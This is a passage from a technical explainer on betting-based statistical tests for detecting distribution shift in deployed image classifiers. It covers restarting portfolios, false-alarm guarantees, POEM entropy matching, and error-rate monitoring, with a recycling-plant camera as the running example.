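The total wealth is the average of B over all divisions w, plus the cash held for portfolios that start later. The recursion resembles the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, except that the money added at each step comes from the original dollar. The total is therefore still a test supermartingale if the reference sample is good, and Ville's inequality applies.

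A universal portfolio may hold the up and down assets at the same time and pay tax on both. The monitor avoids this by betting only the difference between the two holdings. In the simulations, this raised the alarm a median of three observations earlier.

The shares have to add up to one over an endless run, but they should shrink as slowly as possible so that late starters still get something. Liu and colleagues use

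πₛ = log 2 × [1/log(s + 1) − 1/log(s + 2)].

The first portfolio receives 37 cents. After 4,000 photographs, 8.4 cents are left for all later portfolios, and the next one starts with about 1/400,000 of a dollar. Its log wealth must grow by 12.9 to reach a full dollar, and by another 3.0 to reach the threshold of 20. With shares proportional to 1/s², the first increase would have to be 17.1.

The penalty rises slowly from there because it is logarithmic. It is 15.7 after 40,000 photographs without a shift, and 25.9 after a year without one at ten photographs a second. These figures slightly overstate the penalty, because portfolios that started shortly before the shift also contribute to the total.

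Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected delay that grows in the same way, but its constants are large. For the dusty lens with 1,000 reference photographs and 4,000 quiet ones, the bound is about 270,000 photographs. The bound shows how the delay grows, but experiments give a much better estimate of its size.

### Delays after thousands of quiet inputs

Liu and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which standard normal scores rose by one standard deviation after a run with no shift. They also repeated Shaer and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiment with clean images before the corrupted ones. All tests used 1,000 reference values and α = 0.05. The table gives the median delay for different lengths of the run before the shift. The last row shows the delay for a bettor who knows when the shift begins and, from then on, makes the fixed bet that is best in hindsight.

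| Method | Simulated, 0 quiet | 600 | 4,000 | ImageNet-C, 0 quiet | 1,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting portfolio | 22 | 48 | 54 | 17 | 42 | 51 |
| Conditional conformal | 24 | 73 | 216 | 67 | 85 | 245 |
| Standard conformal | 31 | 84 | 227 | 75 | 78 | 264 |
| Best bet in hindsight | 10 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The delays of 67 and 75 on ImageNet-C are mostly due to the warm-up, during which the older methods ignored about 50 corrupted images. When shifts began after 8,000 clean images, the restarting portfolio detected 82% of them within 100 images, and neither of the other methods detected any that quickly. Its advantage was smaller for gradual shifts. When the mean of the simulated scores rose by 0.015 per observation after 4,000 observations without a shift, the median delay was 88 for the restarting portfolio and 179 for the conditional method.

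The older methods were sometimes faster. After 125 clean images, the conditional method needed 28 corrupted images to detect the shift, and the restarting portfolio needed 33. With only 100 reference images, the standard method was faster when up to 1,000 clean images preceded the shift, because it adds clean images to its comparison set while the restarting portfolio keeps incurring a large penalty. For the digital corruptions, the hardest to detect, the standard method was still faster after 8,000 clean images, with a median delay of 384 images compared with 1,065.

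Computation is a bigger obstacle at the plant. Liu and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm, but its running time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of inputs. Processing 12,000 inputs took 43 seconds and 7.8 gigabytes of memory, and they estimate that a computer with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000. A clinic with 20 scans a day would take almost three years to reach that number, but the plant's camera takes that many photographs in 33 minutes.

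A design that needs less computation would keep only a few fixed bets, such as λ = ±0.5, ±1 and ±1.5, and apply the same recursion to each. This takes one multiplication and one addition per bet for each photograph, however long the monitor runs, and the false-alarm guarantee is the same. It should detect a shift almost as quickly, since λ only needs to be roughly right.

### The shortest possible delay

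Any monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms must become slower at detecting shifts as time passes. Liu and colleagues prove this even for a monitor that knows the distributions before and after the shift.

To see why, divide the period from time t to time 2t into m windows of d photographs each. On clean data, the probabilities that the first alarm falls in each window add up to at most α, so at least one window has a probability of at most α/m. Suppose the dust arrives at the start of that window. The monitor must then raise the probability of an alarm from α/m to some useful level q within d dusty photographs. Each photograph adds KL(Q‖P) to the divergence between the clean and dusty streams, so d must be at least roughly q × log(m/α) / KL(Q‖P). A later period is longer and contains more windows of a given length, so the required d grows with the logarithm of t.

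Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found the exact leading term of the minimum detection delay. No monitor with a lifetime limit can reliably detect a shift at a late time T in much fewer than log T / KL(Q‖P) observations. For monitors with an average run length of γ, the minimum expected delay is log γ / KL(Q‖P), which does not depend on when the shift begins. This second result also requires the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations to be at most m/γ. Without this condition, a monitor could appear fast by raising many alarms before the shift.

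They also constructed conformal detectors that reach both limits without knowing either distribution. These detectors start a new bet at every time step and learn from recent ranks which ranks have become more common. They give the lifetime limit if the starting amounts add up to one dollar, and the average run length if every bet starts with a full dollar. New inputs enter the comparison set, but they have little effect on it after a long period without a shift. For example, 100 dusty photographs make up only about 2% of a set that also contains 4,000 clean ones.

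The optimality results hold only as T or γ tends to infinity. The simulations used a simpler detector, with one fixed bet instead of bets learned from the ranks. At the latest shift times, it detected the shift about 350 times faster than an ordinary conformal martingale with the same bet. But that bet loses more than 1.0 in log wealth per observation before the shift, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit over a monitor that learns to bet less.

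### Choosing between the two guarantees

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that a monitor cannot have both a finite average run length and a lifetime false-alarm probability below one, because the average is infinite if there is any chance that the monitor never raises a false alarm.

The table compares the options for the recycling plant, where the camera takes ten photographs a second all year. The delays are rough estimates that assume the bettor knows the source distribution and the best λ for the dusty lens.

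| Guarantee | Delay in photographs | Delay in seconds | False alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run length of one day | 219 | 22 | up to 365 a year on average |
| Average run length of one year | 313 | 31 | up to one a year on average |
| Average run length of 20 years | 361 | 36 | at most a 5% chance of any in the first year |
| Lifetime limit of 5%, shift after one year | 463 | 46 | at most a 5% chance of any, ever |

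If a false alarm leads to ten minutes of unnecessary cleaning, the engineers can choose the average run length according to how many such cleanings they will accept. They can choose a long one, because making it ten times longer adds only about 37 photographs to the delay.

If a false alarm could lead the plant to replace a good model, the choice of false-alarm limit depends on how long the monitor is planned to run. If it will be switched off after N photographs, a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a threshold of N/α keeps the probability of any false alarm during the run at or below α. This procedure is equivalent to dividing one dollar equally among N starting times. The third row of the table uses this threshold, with N equal to one year of photographs and α equal to 5%. If there is no end date, or if someone may extend the run, the engineers need a lifetime limit.

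At the plant, detection takes 15 seconds longer with the lifetime limit than with an average run length of one year. In a clinic with 20 scans a day, a shift of the same size that began after a year would take about 13 days to detect with the lifetime limit, instead of seven. That delay may be a good reason for the clinic to accept an occasional false alarm, if a technician can check the scanner cheaply.

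### What a reset does to the number of false alarms

Suppose a monitor with a lifetime false-alarm limit of 5% raises an alarm, the engineers find nothing wrong, and they reset the wealth to 1. If the lens is still clean, the new run again has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least two false alarms is therefore at most 0.25%, and the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.05 + 0.05² + 0.05³ + …, or about 0.053. With the conditional method, this calculation assumes a good reference sample, because the error in a bad one could trigger another alarm after every reset.

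Scheduled resets can cause many more false alarms. If the engineers restart the test every morning, whether or not it has sounded, each day has a new 5% risk of a false alarm, and they should expect up to 18 a year. False alarms also accumulate, but more slowly, if they collect a new reference sample and start a new test after each real change, because each test has its own 5% risk. To keep the total risk at 5%, they can give the first test 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, which raises the alarm thresholds to 40 for the first test, 80 for the second and 160 for the third.

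A monitor that controls the average run length is meant to be reset after an alarm. *Conformal e-testing* (2020) studies a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure that restarts after every alarm, and counts its alarms on unchanged data. The expected gap between false alarms is at least γ observations, so their long-run rate is at most one per γ observations. With γ = 100,000, the plant could have a false alarm about every three hours. Repeated alarms on a real stream may also mean the shift is still there.

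## Limiting model updates with the betting evidence

The bettor at the recycling plant raises alarms, but its bet size λ also carries information about the shift. A positive λ means that recent entropies have mostly been higher than usual, a negative λ means that they have mostly been lower, and a large value in either direction suggests a large change. In protected online entropy matching (POEM), Bar and colleagues use λ to decide how far to change the classifier after each photograph. POEM changes the classifier a lot when λ is large in either direction and hardly at all when it is near zero. The idea comes from a method for correcting forecasts in which winning bets are exactly linked to better predictions.

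### How a winning bet improves a forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts a number y every day by giving a full probability distribution for it, with density f and distribution function F. If the forecasts are right, u = F(y) is uniform on [0, 1], and a bettor can test them with the usual factor 1 + λ(u − 1/2). Vovk (2021), in *Protected probabilistic regression*, turns the bettor's success into a correction. The factor is a likelihood ratio, so multiplying the original density by it gives a new density,

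f′(y) = f(y) × [1 + λ(F(y) − 1/2)].

The bettor's wealth then equals the density of the observed values under the corrected forecasts divided by their density under the original forecasts. So a bettor who has multiplied the money by 1,000 has also found forecasts under which the data were 1,000 times as likely as under the original ones.

Vovk simulated a forecaster who always predicts a standard normal distribution. The first 1,000 observations followed this distribution, and the next 1,000 had a mean of 1 instead of 0. The bettor split the money between λ = −1, 0 and 1, and redistributed 1% of it equally among them before every observation. The bettor's wealth had fallen to 0.011 by the time of the change and ended at about 10⁹¹, so the corrected forecasts were a little worse than the originals before the change and far better afterwards. They were still not right, because a linear bet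 can change a density only by a limited amount. Even λ = 2 moves the median forecast from 0 to only about 0.54, while the true median after the change is 1.

Corrections can also make good forecasts worse. Vovk calls the largest possible increase in total log loss the "price of protection", where log loss is minus the logarithm of the density given to the data. To limit this increase, he averages four bettors, one of whom never bets and so keeps a starting wealth of 1. The average wealth therefore cannot fall below 1/4, and the total log loss can rise by at most log 4 ≈ 1.39 over the whole stream, whatever its length or values.

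*Protected probabilistic classification* (Vovk, Petej and Gammerman, 2021) extends the method to class probabilities. One of its tests used records of a Portuguese bank's sales calls from 2008 to 2013, in which the success rate rose from 3.5% in the training data to 14.0% in the test data. The probability that a random forest classifier scored a successful call above an unsuccessful one was 0.692 before the correction and 0.898 after it. Petej has since released a Python package for correcting classifiers under shift (*Protected Probabilistic Classification Library*, 2025).

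These corrections need labels, because the bet can't be settled without the right answer. When Vovk and colleagues revealed the outcome of only every hundredth call, the improvement was smaller. On a similar stream of electricity prices, the improvement was marginal.

### From the bet to a target entropy

The plant has no labels, so Bar and colleagues apply Vovk's formula to the classifier's entropies instead of its predictions. Integrating the factor 1 + λ(u − 1/2) from 0 to u gives a distribution function,

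Q(u) = λu²/2 + (1 − λ/2)u = u − (λ/2)u(1 − u).

Q is the bettor's current estimate of how u is distributed. In the dusty-lens example, the estimate is exact when λ = 1.2. A photograph with u = 0.9 then has Q(u) = 0.846, because its entropy is at least as high as that of 90% of source photographs but only 84.6% of dusty ones. POEM looks up the entropy at the 84.6th percentile of the reference sample and uses that as the photograph's target.

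The table shows the target percentile for several photographs and bet sizes.

| Present percentile u | Target at λ = 1.2 | Target at λ = 0.1 | Target at λ = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.488 | 0.650 |
| 0.7 | 0.574 | 0.690 | 0.826 |
| 0.9 | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.954 |

For example, the photograph with a probability of 0.9 for glass has an entropy of 0.39, at the 70th percentile. With λ = 1.2, the target is the entropy at the 57.4th percentile. If that is 0.28, the classifier would reach it by raising the probability of glass to about 0.94 and dividing the rest equally among the other classes. With λ = −1.2, the target is the entropy at the 82.6th percentile. If that is 0.55, the classifier would have to lower the probability of glass to about 0.84.

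POEM then takes one small gradient step that reduces the loss

½(H − H̃)²,

where H̃ is the target. One step usually doesn't reach the target, and because it changes parameters that all photographs share, it also alters the entropies of later ones.

### Why the target can lie above the present entropy

Entropy minimisation always pushes the entropy H down, because it treats zero as the ideal for every photograph. The slope of its loss with respect to H is always 1, even on clean data. The slope of the matching loss is H − H̃, if the target H̃ stays fixed during the step. In the glass example, this slope is 0.11 for λ = 1.2 and −0.16 for λ = −1.2. If λ is zero, the target equals the current entropy and the slope is zero.

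This gives POEM a way to limit overconfidence that entropy minimisation lacks. If updates make the classifier too confident, u tends to be low, the bettor switches to a negative λ, and the targets rise above the current entropies.

Bar and colleagues illustrate the difference with their two bell curves. When the data hadn't changed, entropy minimisation ruined the best possible classifier, while entropy matching kept the boundary close to its best position, 0. They then moved both curves one unit to the right, which moved the best boundary to 1. The old boundary classifies about 74% of these points correctly and the best one about 84%. Entropy matching essentially restored the original accuracy, while entropy minimisation again gave every point the same label. For this demonstration, they calculated the targets from the full sets of old and new entropies, which is much easier than learning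 them from a stream.

This limit on updates is weak for a classifier that has already collapsed. The formula for Q moves percentiles most in the middle of the range and not at all at 0 and 1. With POEM's settings, |λ| stays below 1.88, so a photograph at the first percentile always gets a target below the second percentile. If nearly all entropies are close to zero, so are the targets. Bar and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also help decide when to reset the model to its original state, but POEM has no reset.

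### What the optimal-transport result proves

Optimal transport is the mathematical study of how to turn one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible. Bar and colleagues prove that POEM's targets achieve this under three assumptions:

- the source distribution function F is continuous and invertible
- the test entropies have a continuous distribution
- the bet equals the true likelihood ratio between test and source entropies.

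Let G be the distribution function of the test entropies. The best possible bet then gives Q(u) = G(F⁻¹(u)), and since u = F(H), the target is

H̃ = F⁻¹(G(H)).

This formula gives the photograph with the median test entropy the median source entropy as its target, and does the same at every other percentile, so the targets follow the source distribution exactly. No other way of matching the source distribution moves the entropies a shorter distance on average, because entropies lie on a line and any rearrangement would make some of them cross. The Wasserstein distance measures this average movement. If the test distribution has not changed from the source, G equals F and every photograph keeps its entropy.

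The third assumption rarely holds in practice, because the bettor has to learn λ from past photographs and can only make linear bets. With |λ| below 1.88, a target is at most about 23 percentile points from the current entropy. If a shift widens the spread of u but leaves its mean at 1/2, λ stays near zero and POEM makes almost no change, although the ideal map would move values at both ends towards the middle.

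The result also shows only that the targets are the nearest set of entropies with the right distribution. It doesn't involve classes, so it doesn't show that reaching the targets makes the predictions more accurate.

### The algorithm, photograph by photograph

Before deployment, the engineers run the original classifier on unlabelled source photographs and store the entropies of its predictions. POEM starts with λ = 0 and then repeats six steps.

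1. The current classifier predicts the class of the new photograph.
2. The monitor computes the entropy H and its percentile u in the reference sample.
3. The monitor settles the bet by multiplying the wealth by 1 + λ(u − 1/2).
4. It computes Q(u) and looks up the target entropy H̃.
5. The classifier takes a gradient step towards H̃.
6. The learner of λ uses u to choose the next bet.

Only the scale and offset parameters of the normalisation layers change, as in Tent. Bar and colleagues used networks that normalise each image separately, so they could update the model after a single image instead of collecting a batch.

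For the first 100 inputs, the bettor bets but the model doesn't change. The delay gives λ time to move away from zero if there is a shift, and reduces the effect of noise in the early data. By a rough calculation, λ is typically within about 0.13 of zero after 100 clean photographs and about 0.4 after 100 dusty ones.

In their main experiments, Bar and colleagues also ignore uncertain predictions when they update the model. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) explains the usual reasoning. Many shifts make a model less confident without changing its predicted class, and low-entropy inputs are likely to be of this kind. High-entropy inputs can give noisy gradients and make the model unstable. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the cutoff is E₀ = 0.4 log 1000 ≈ 2.76. An image above it still affects the wealth and λ, but it causes no gradient step. For the others, the algorithm multiplies the loss by

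exp[2(E₀ − H)],

which is 1 at the cutoff and about 251 at zero entropy, so confident predictions have far more influence. The same rule would put the cutoff at 0.44 for the plant's three classes. The glass photograph with an entropy of 0.39 would cause an update, but most photographs that dust has made very uncertain would not.

POEM scales its updates by λ, and none of its six steps compares the wealth with an alarm threshold, so the model can change before the evidence is significant. In the dusty-lens example, the wealth is typically around 12 when the first update becomes possible, short of the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level. The model also changes a little on clean data whenever λ happens to differ from zero.

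POEM therefore adapts the model gradually instead of switching adaptation on or off, which has advantages for small shifts. The model can start to improve before the evidence is conclusive, and a slightly wrong λ does little damage at each step. But no rule limits how much the model can change over many steps.

POEM can also be slow to adjust after a shift ends. Suppose λ has reached 0.7 after 400 dusty photographs and a worker then wipes the lens. If the classifier hadn't changed in the meantime, λ would take roughly 900 clean photographs to fall by half. Until λ reaches zero, the targets for clean photographs are too low.

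### Results on corrupted images

Bar and colleagues (2024) set aside a quarter of the ImageNet validation images as the reference sample and tested the methods on corrupted versions of the rest. Each run used one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, and they repeated the experiments ten times with different samples.

They compared POEM with Tent and three other methods. EATA skips high-entropy inputs and discourages large changes to the model. SAR also skips such inputs, and it resets the model if its average entropy becomes too small. CoTTA trains on averaged predictions and occasionally restores some of the original parameters. The table gives the average accuracy for a vision transformer and for ResNet50, an older and less accurate network.

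| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.65% | 31.44% |
| Tent | 62.21% | 25.46% |
| CoTTA | 55.34% | 23.90% |
| SAR | 64.03% | 36.01% |
| EATA | 64.14% | 38.63% |
| POEM without cutoff and weights | 60.64% | 32.49% |
| POEM | 67.36% | 38.90% |

On the vision transformer, POEM had the highest accuracy for all 15 corruptions. Its lead over EATA averaged 3.2 percentage points.

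The version of POEM without the cutoff and weights also improved on the unadapted model, but on the transformer it did worse than Tent, SAR and EATA, so entropy matching alone doesn't explain POEM's lead. The weights favour confident predictions, but they also enlarge the update steps by up to 251 times. Some of the benefit may therefore come from faster learning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

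The ResNet50 average covers results that differ widely between corruptions. POEM was the best method on nine corruptions, but its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted model on four others: defocus blur, snow, frost and elastic distortion. The table shows these four and three more.

| Corruption, ResNet50 | No adaptation | EATA | POEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.11% | 31.22% | 39.90% |
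| Motion blur | 21.44% | 29.41% | 38.01% |
| Fog | 33.98% | 47.30% | 35.63% |
| Defocus blur | 19.82% | 18.41% | 18.86% |
| Frost | 47.00% | 45.02% | 42.72% |
| Elastic distortion | 18.55% | 28.18% | 9.06% |
| Snow | 40.30% | 45.11% | 21.59% |

On snow and elastic distortion, adaptation with POEM roughly halved the model's accuracy, while EATA raised accuracy on both. On fog, POEM's average had a standard error of 7.5 points over ten runs, which means individual runs differed by tens of points. SAR also did badly with this network on fog and elastic distortion, so the problem isn't specific to entropy matching. But EATA had almost the same average as POEM, and it never fell more than two points below the unadapted model. Engineers who care most about the worst case would do better with EATA on this network.

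Bar and colleagues also tested streams that changed from one corruption to the next. With the vision transformer, POEM improved accuracy even when each corruption lasted only 100 images. With ResNet50, its advantage became clear at about 500 images per corruption. At 2,000 images, POEM was 1.27 points more accurate than EATA and 4.64 points more accurate than the unadapted model.

The methods differed less on smaller datasets. On streams of 112,500 corrupted CIFAR images, POEM was competitive with the other methods and about twice as fast as SAR. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in photographs, paintings and clip art, all the methods gave only modest gains, and POEM did about as well as SAR. POEM was also less sensitive than Tent and SAR to the learning rate, the setting that scales each gradient step.

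### How little the model changes on clean images

POEM's main advantage is that it changes the model less than the other methods do when the data have not shifted. Bar and colleagues ran all the methods on clean ImageNet images and measured the change in the parameters as the sum of the squared differences from the original model. With ResNet50, this was 0.17 for POEM, 5.90 for Tent, 8.14 for SAR and 10.53 for EATA. With the vision transformer, it was 0.32 for POEM and 0.86 for SAR, the next lowest.

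On clean images, the methods differ little in accuracy but more in how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. ResNet50's accuracy was 79.95% both without adaptation and with POEM, and even Tent lowered it by only about 0.3 points. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.4 percentage points both without adaptation and with POEM, but 7.1 points with EATA and 8.9 with Tent.

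This "no-harm" effect depends on λ staying near zero, and two things can prevent that even if the classifier works well. One is error in the reference sample, which typically moves λ only about 0.03 away from zero with the 12,500 reference images used in these experiments. With 100 images, it would move λ by about 0.35, and POEM would keep pushing a good model towards slightly wrong entropies.

The other is a change in class frequencies. When cardboard grows to three quarters of the plant's waste, as in the earlier example, λ settles near −1.5. A typical piece of cardboard at the 25th percentile then gets a target at the 39th, so POEM trains the classifier to be less sure about cardboard, even though its error rate has fallen.

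### Later comparisons

The 2024 survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* lists entropy matching among the ways to adapt a model, but some later experiments leave it out. Niu and colleagues compare their 2025 method on ImageNet-C with seven others, including Tent, EATA and the newer entropy-based method DeYO, but not POEM. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) proposes a replacement for the entropy loss and tests it in Tent, EATA, SAR and similar methods.

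Averages from different papers are a poor substitute for a direct comparison. The unadapted vision transformer in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* is 38.8% accurate on a stream of ImageNet-C corruptions, compared with 51.65% for the one Bar and colleagues used. A method could therefore score below 67.36% and still improve accuracy more, so it is unclear how POEM ranks among current methods.

*POEM* (2025) describes a different method with the same name. It looks for additional reliable samples, can be added to Tent, EATA, SAR or DeYO, and uses no betting test.

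### What the wealth measures after the first update

Bar and colleagues tracked the bettor's wealth for a ResNet50 model on slightly brightened images. The wealth reached about 10²⁰⁰ without adaptation, but with adaptation it grew at first and then levelled off. They interpret the plateau as a sign that the new entropies have become statistically indistinguishable from the source entropies.

That is a little too strong, since a straight-line bet responds only to the mean of u. More importantly, an update can match the entropies without restoring accuracy. If an update made the classifier swap its probabilities for glass and cardboard on every photograph, the entropies and the wealth would stay the same, but the arm would put glass with the cardboard.

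The first update also changes what an alarm means. Before it, u compares the original classifier's entropies on new photographs with its entropies on source photographs. A difference means the photographs have changed, unless it comes from errors in the reference sample or dependence between photographs. After the update, u compares the adapted classifier's entropies on new photographs with the original classifier's entropies on source photographs. The update itself can alter the entropies of clean photographs, so a bettor may win even when the lens is clean. If the classifier has adapted to dust, the bettor may also win nothing while the lens is still dusty.

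In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found both effects in forecasting systems. They question designs in which a monitor bets on the output of the model that is adapting, and cite POEM as an example. Their own system corrects a fixed model's forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and road traffic, and learns from the true values as they become known. A conformal test martingale monitors the errors.

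In one simulation, the process behind the data never changed, but the system's own learning set off false alarms in the monitor. Versions of the system that learned the size of the random errors as they ran raised an alarm in all 60 runs, unless they had a longer warm-up or a good starting value. Versions that kept this estimate fixed raised an alarm in only 1 to 3 of 60 runs.

Han and colleagues also introduced lasting changes into real data. The adapting system adjusted to such a change within 96 time steps, the length of one forecast. A Shiryaev–Roberts-type detector applied to the fixed model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of the 45 runs with a change, and in none of the 45 matching runs without one. The same detector applied to the adapting system's errors raised no alarms in the 45 runs with a change.

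Their numbers don't apply to POEM, which has no labels and bets on entropies. On their real data, even the fixed model's errors set off alarms, and many of the false alarms arose because successive forecasts overlapped and shared most of their true values. But adaptation hid a shift in the same way in the brightness experiment, where the wealth levelled off although the images stayed too bright.

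The engineers can avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the original classifier and having a separate bettor bet on the entropies of the copy's predictions. That bettor keeps testing whether the photographs have changed, whatever happens to the adapted classifier. This requires a second prediction for every photograph.

### What is proved and what is only observed

Bar and colleagues' proofs concern the bets and the targets. Their limit on false alarms holds even when the classifier changes, because each update finishes before the next photograph arrives. But it holds only while the adapted classifier's entropies follow the source distribution, regardless of the earlier values. The regret bound concerns the choice of λ, and the transport result describes the targets for an ideal bet.

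POEM has not been proven to preserve or improve accuracy. The no-harm effect was observed on clean ImageNet images with two networks, and the losses on snow and elastic distortion show that it doesn't extend to all shifted data. Bar and colleagues expect that POEM may also fail in other settings, especially under aggressive shifts, and they leave the question of when entropy matching is better than entropy minimisation to future work.

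POEM lacks the most useful property of Vovk's method, in which the bettor's wealth measures exactly how much the corrections have improved the forecasts. Vovk's method also limits how much the corrections can worsen the forecasts on any sequence of data. Both results require the true labels. POEM doesn't use labels, so its wealth measures only a mismatch between entropies, and no comparable limit applies to the increase in its error rate.

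*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) shows why this gap is hard to close. Labels can change while the inputs stay the same, as with the customer's new rule on black trays, so no method that uses only inputs can usefully bound how much the labels have changed. Any guarantee about accuracy therefore needs some labels or an assumption about how labels depend on inputs.

With such assumptions, they calculate an upper limit on how much a proposed update could raise the error, and keep the old model unless the limit shows an improvement. This worked in simple simulations with few possible inputs. They also tried the calculation on Tent's updates for corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, where the assumptions don't hold. The method rejected every update, and one term alone in the limit averaged 45.9 percentage points. They consider it an open problem to find a useful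 guarantee for adapting neural networks without such restrictions.

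## Checking whether the model's error has become too high

An entropy monitor can react to harmless changes and miss harmful ones, so engineers may prefer to test the error rate directly. This is straightforward if correct labels are available for part of the stream. Without labels, the test has to use a proxy for the error, and its guarantee depends on an assumption about how closely the proxy tracks the error.

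### Two bounds and a tolerance

Suppose a worker takes one random item off the belt every minute and records a loss z, which is 1 if the classifier got the item's class wrong and 0 otherwise. The choice must be random, because a worker who mostly picked items that looked hard to classify would make the error seem higher than it is.

Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, the average of the model's expected loss over all inputs since deployment:

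R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ)/t,

where Rₖ is the expected loss on input number k. The null hypothesis is that R̄ₜ never exceeds the source risk R₀ by more than a tolerance. The engineers know neither risk exactly. They compute an upper confidence bound U on R₀ from labelled source photographs and a lower confidence bound Lₜ on R̄ₜ from the worker's checks, and the alarm sounds when

Lₜ > U + tolerance.

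An ordinary confidence bound is enough for U because the source sample has a fixed size. Lₜ must stay valid even though the engineers look at it after every check, so it requires a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability.

The engineers can use bets to compute a lower bound on the model's error rate. For every candidate error rate m, a separate bettor starts with one dollar and bets that the true rate is higher. After each prediction, the bettor's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(z − m), where z is the error on that prediction and λ is between 0 and 1/m. If the true rate is constant, the bettor for that rate has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40 dollars, by Ville's inequality. The engineers discard each m when its bettor reaches 40 dollars. The lowest m that remains is the lower bound, and the chance that it ever rises above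 the true rate is at most 2.5%.

If both bounds are correct, the alarm can sound only when the running risk exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong at any point in the run, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%.

The argument works for any kind of shift, as long as the losses are bounded and the inputs are independent. When the error rate drifts, the betting bound no longer covers the average, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence based on the observed variance of the losses. Their method also accepts labels that arrive late or in batches, but waiting for them adds to the detection delay.

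They tried it on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the corruptions they show, only shifting the digit sideways was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. They also monitored a classifier on CIFAR-10 images with three levels of fog. This classifier outputs a set of candidate classes and should miss the right one at most 10% of the time. Only the thickest fog consistently raised the miss rate by more than their tolerance of five points.

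### How averaging from the start delays the alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas ran one simulation with 1,000 labelled source examples, which put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. They tolerated an increase of five points. Suppose the plant uses the same figures and its classifier has a measured source error of 4%. (The 2.5-point margin would actually be smaller at such a low error.) The alarm then sounds when Lₜ passes 4 + 2.5 + 5 = 11.5%.

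If the classifier gets 20% of items wrong from the first day, the bettor against m = 11.5% needs about 123 checks, or roughly two hours, to reach 40 dollars.

Now suppose the error stays at 4% for the first 4,000 checks, almost three days, and then jumps to 20%. After k further checks the running risk is

(0.04 × 4,000 + 0.20 × k)/(4,000 + k).

This passes 11.5% only when k reaches about 3,530, roughly 59 hours after the jump. The allowance for chance in Lₜ adds about another thousand checks.

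A tighter bound would not help much, because the hypothesis remains true long after the jump. The running risk stays below 9%, the source error plus the tolerance, for the first 1,818 checks after the jump. During those 30 hours, the arm missorts one in five items, yet an alarm would be false by the test's definition.

One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this gives an average run length of at least 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm level of each test. At δ = 5%, the guarantee is only 20 observations, so each test needs a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another method for detecting harmful shifts, and its expected detection delay is shorter the more the shift raises the loss.

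### Testing the present error instead of the average

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, change the hypothesis. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given everything seen so far, is at most a fixed limit r at every single step. One bettor tests it with the factor

1 + λₜ(zₜ − r), with λₜ from 0 up to 1/r.

Under the null hypothesis, the wealth is a test supermartingale, so the usual limit on false alarms holds. The test needs a bounded loss and a label after each prediction. It doesn't need independent inputs, and because r is a fixed number, it doesn't need a source sample either.

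The new hypothesis becomes false as soon as the error jumps, but whether the bettor notices depends on how λ follows the data. Timans and colleagues use

λ = (μ̂ − r)/(σ̂² + (μ̂ − r)²),

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of past losses. They replace negative values with zero and cap λ at 1/(2r). With r = 9% and μ̂ taken over all past checks, the plant's bettor would stake nothing for the first 1,818 checks after the jump, because μ̂ is below r until then. The old delay has come back through the choice of bet.

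If μ̂ and σ̂² are computed from only the last 50 checks, the bettor starts betting after about 16 bad checks. By a rough calculation, the wealth reaches 20 after about 150. Timans and colleagues recommend such a window, but warn that a short one can raise the chance of false alarms. The lifetime guarantee still holds if λ is set from recent losses alone, but not if old bets are dropped from the wealth, because that amounts to resetting the wealth repeatedly.

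Betting tests can also monitor many settings of a model at once. The plant might send a photograph to a human whenever the entropy of the model's prediction exceeds a cut-off, and each possible cut-off would have its own bettor. The engineers can see which cut-offs are still acceptable, and if none are, the model needs a larger change. The false-alarm guarantee holds for each cut-off separately, so it does not cover a rule that keeps switching to whichever cut-off looks best.

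In one experiment, the model had to flag images from outside its training classes, and the share of such images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. Simply comparing the running average loss with the 10% limit raised many false alarms. Among the methods that kept their guarantee, the betting test had the shortest delays.

### Replacing the labels with an estimate

The simplest substitute for a label is the model's own confidence. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) applies the same kind of bet to software that follows an object through a video. The bettor wins when the predicted box overlaps too little with the true one or, if there are no labels, when the tracker's confidence is low. In the second case, the false-alarm limit applies to the confidence, which can stay high after the tracker has drifted away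 from its target.

Zhang and colleagues instead test average risk by using a few true labels to correct the bias in a second model's estimates, building on a general technique called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the second model estimates the error of the plant's model at 8% over all photographs. On the few that the worker has checked, it estimates 7%, but the true error is 10%. The corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%, with an allowance for chance that shrinks as labels accumulate.

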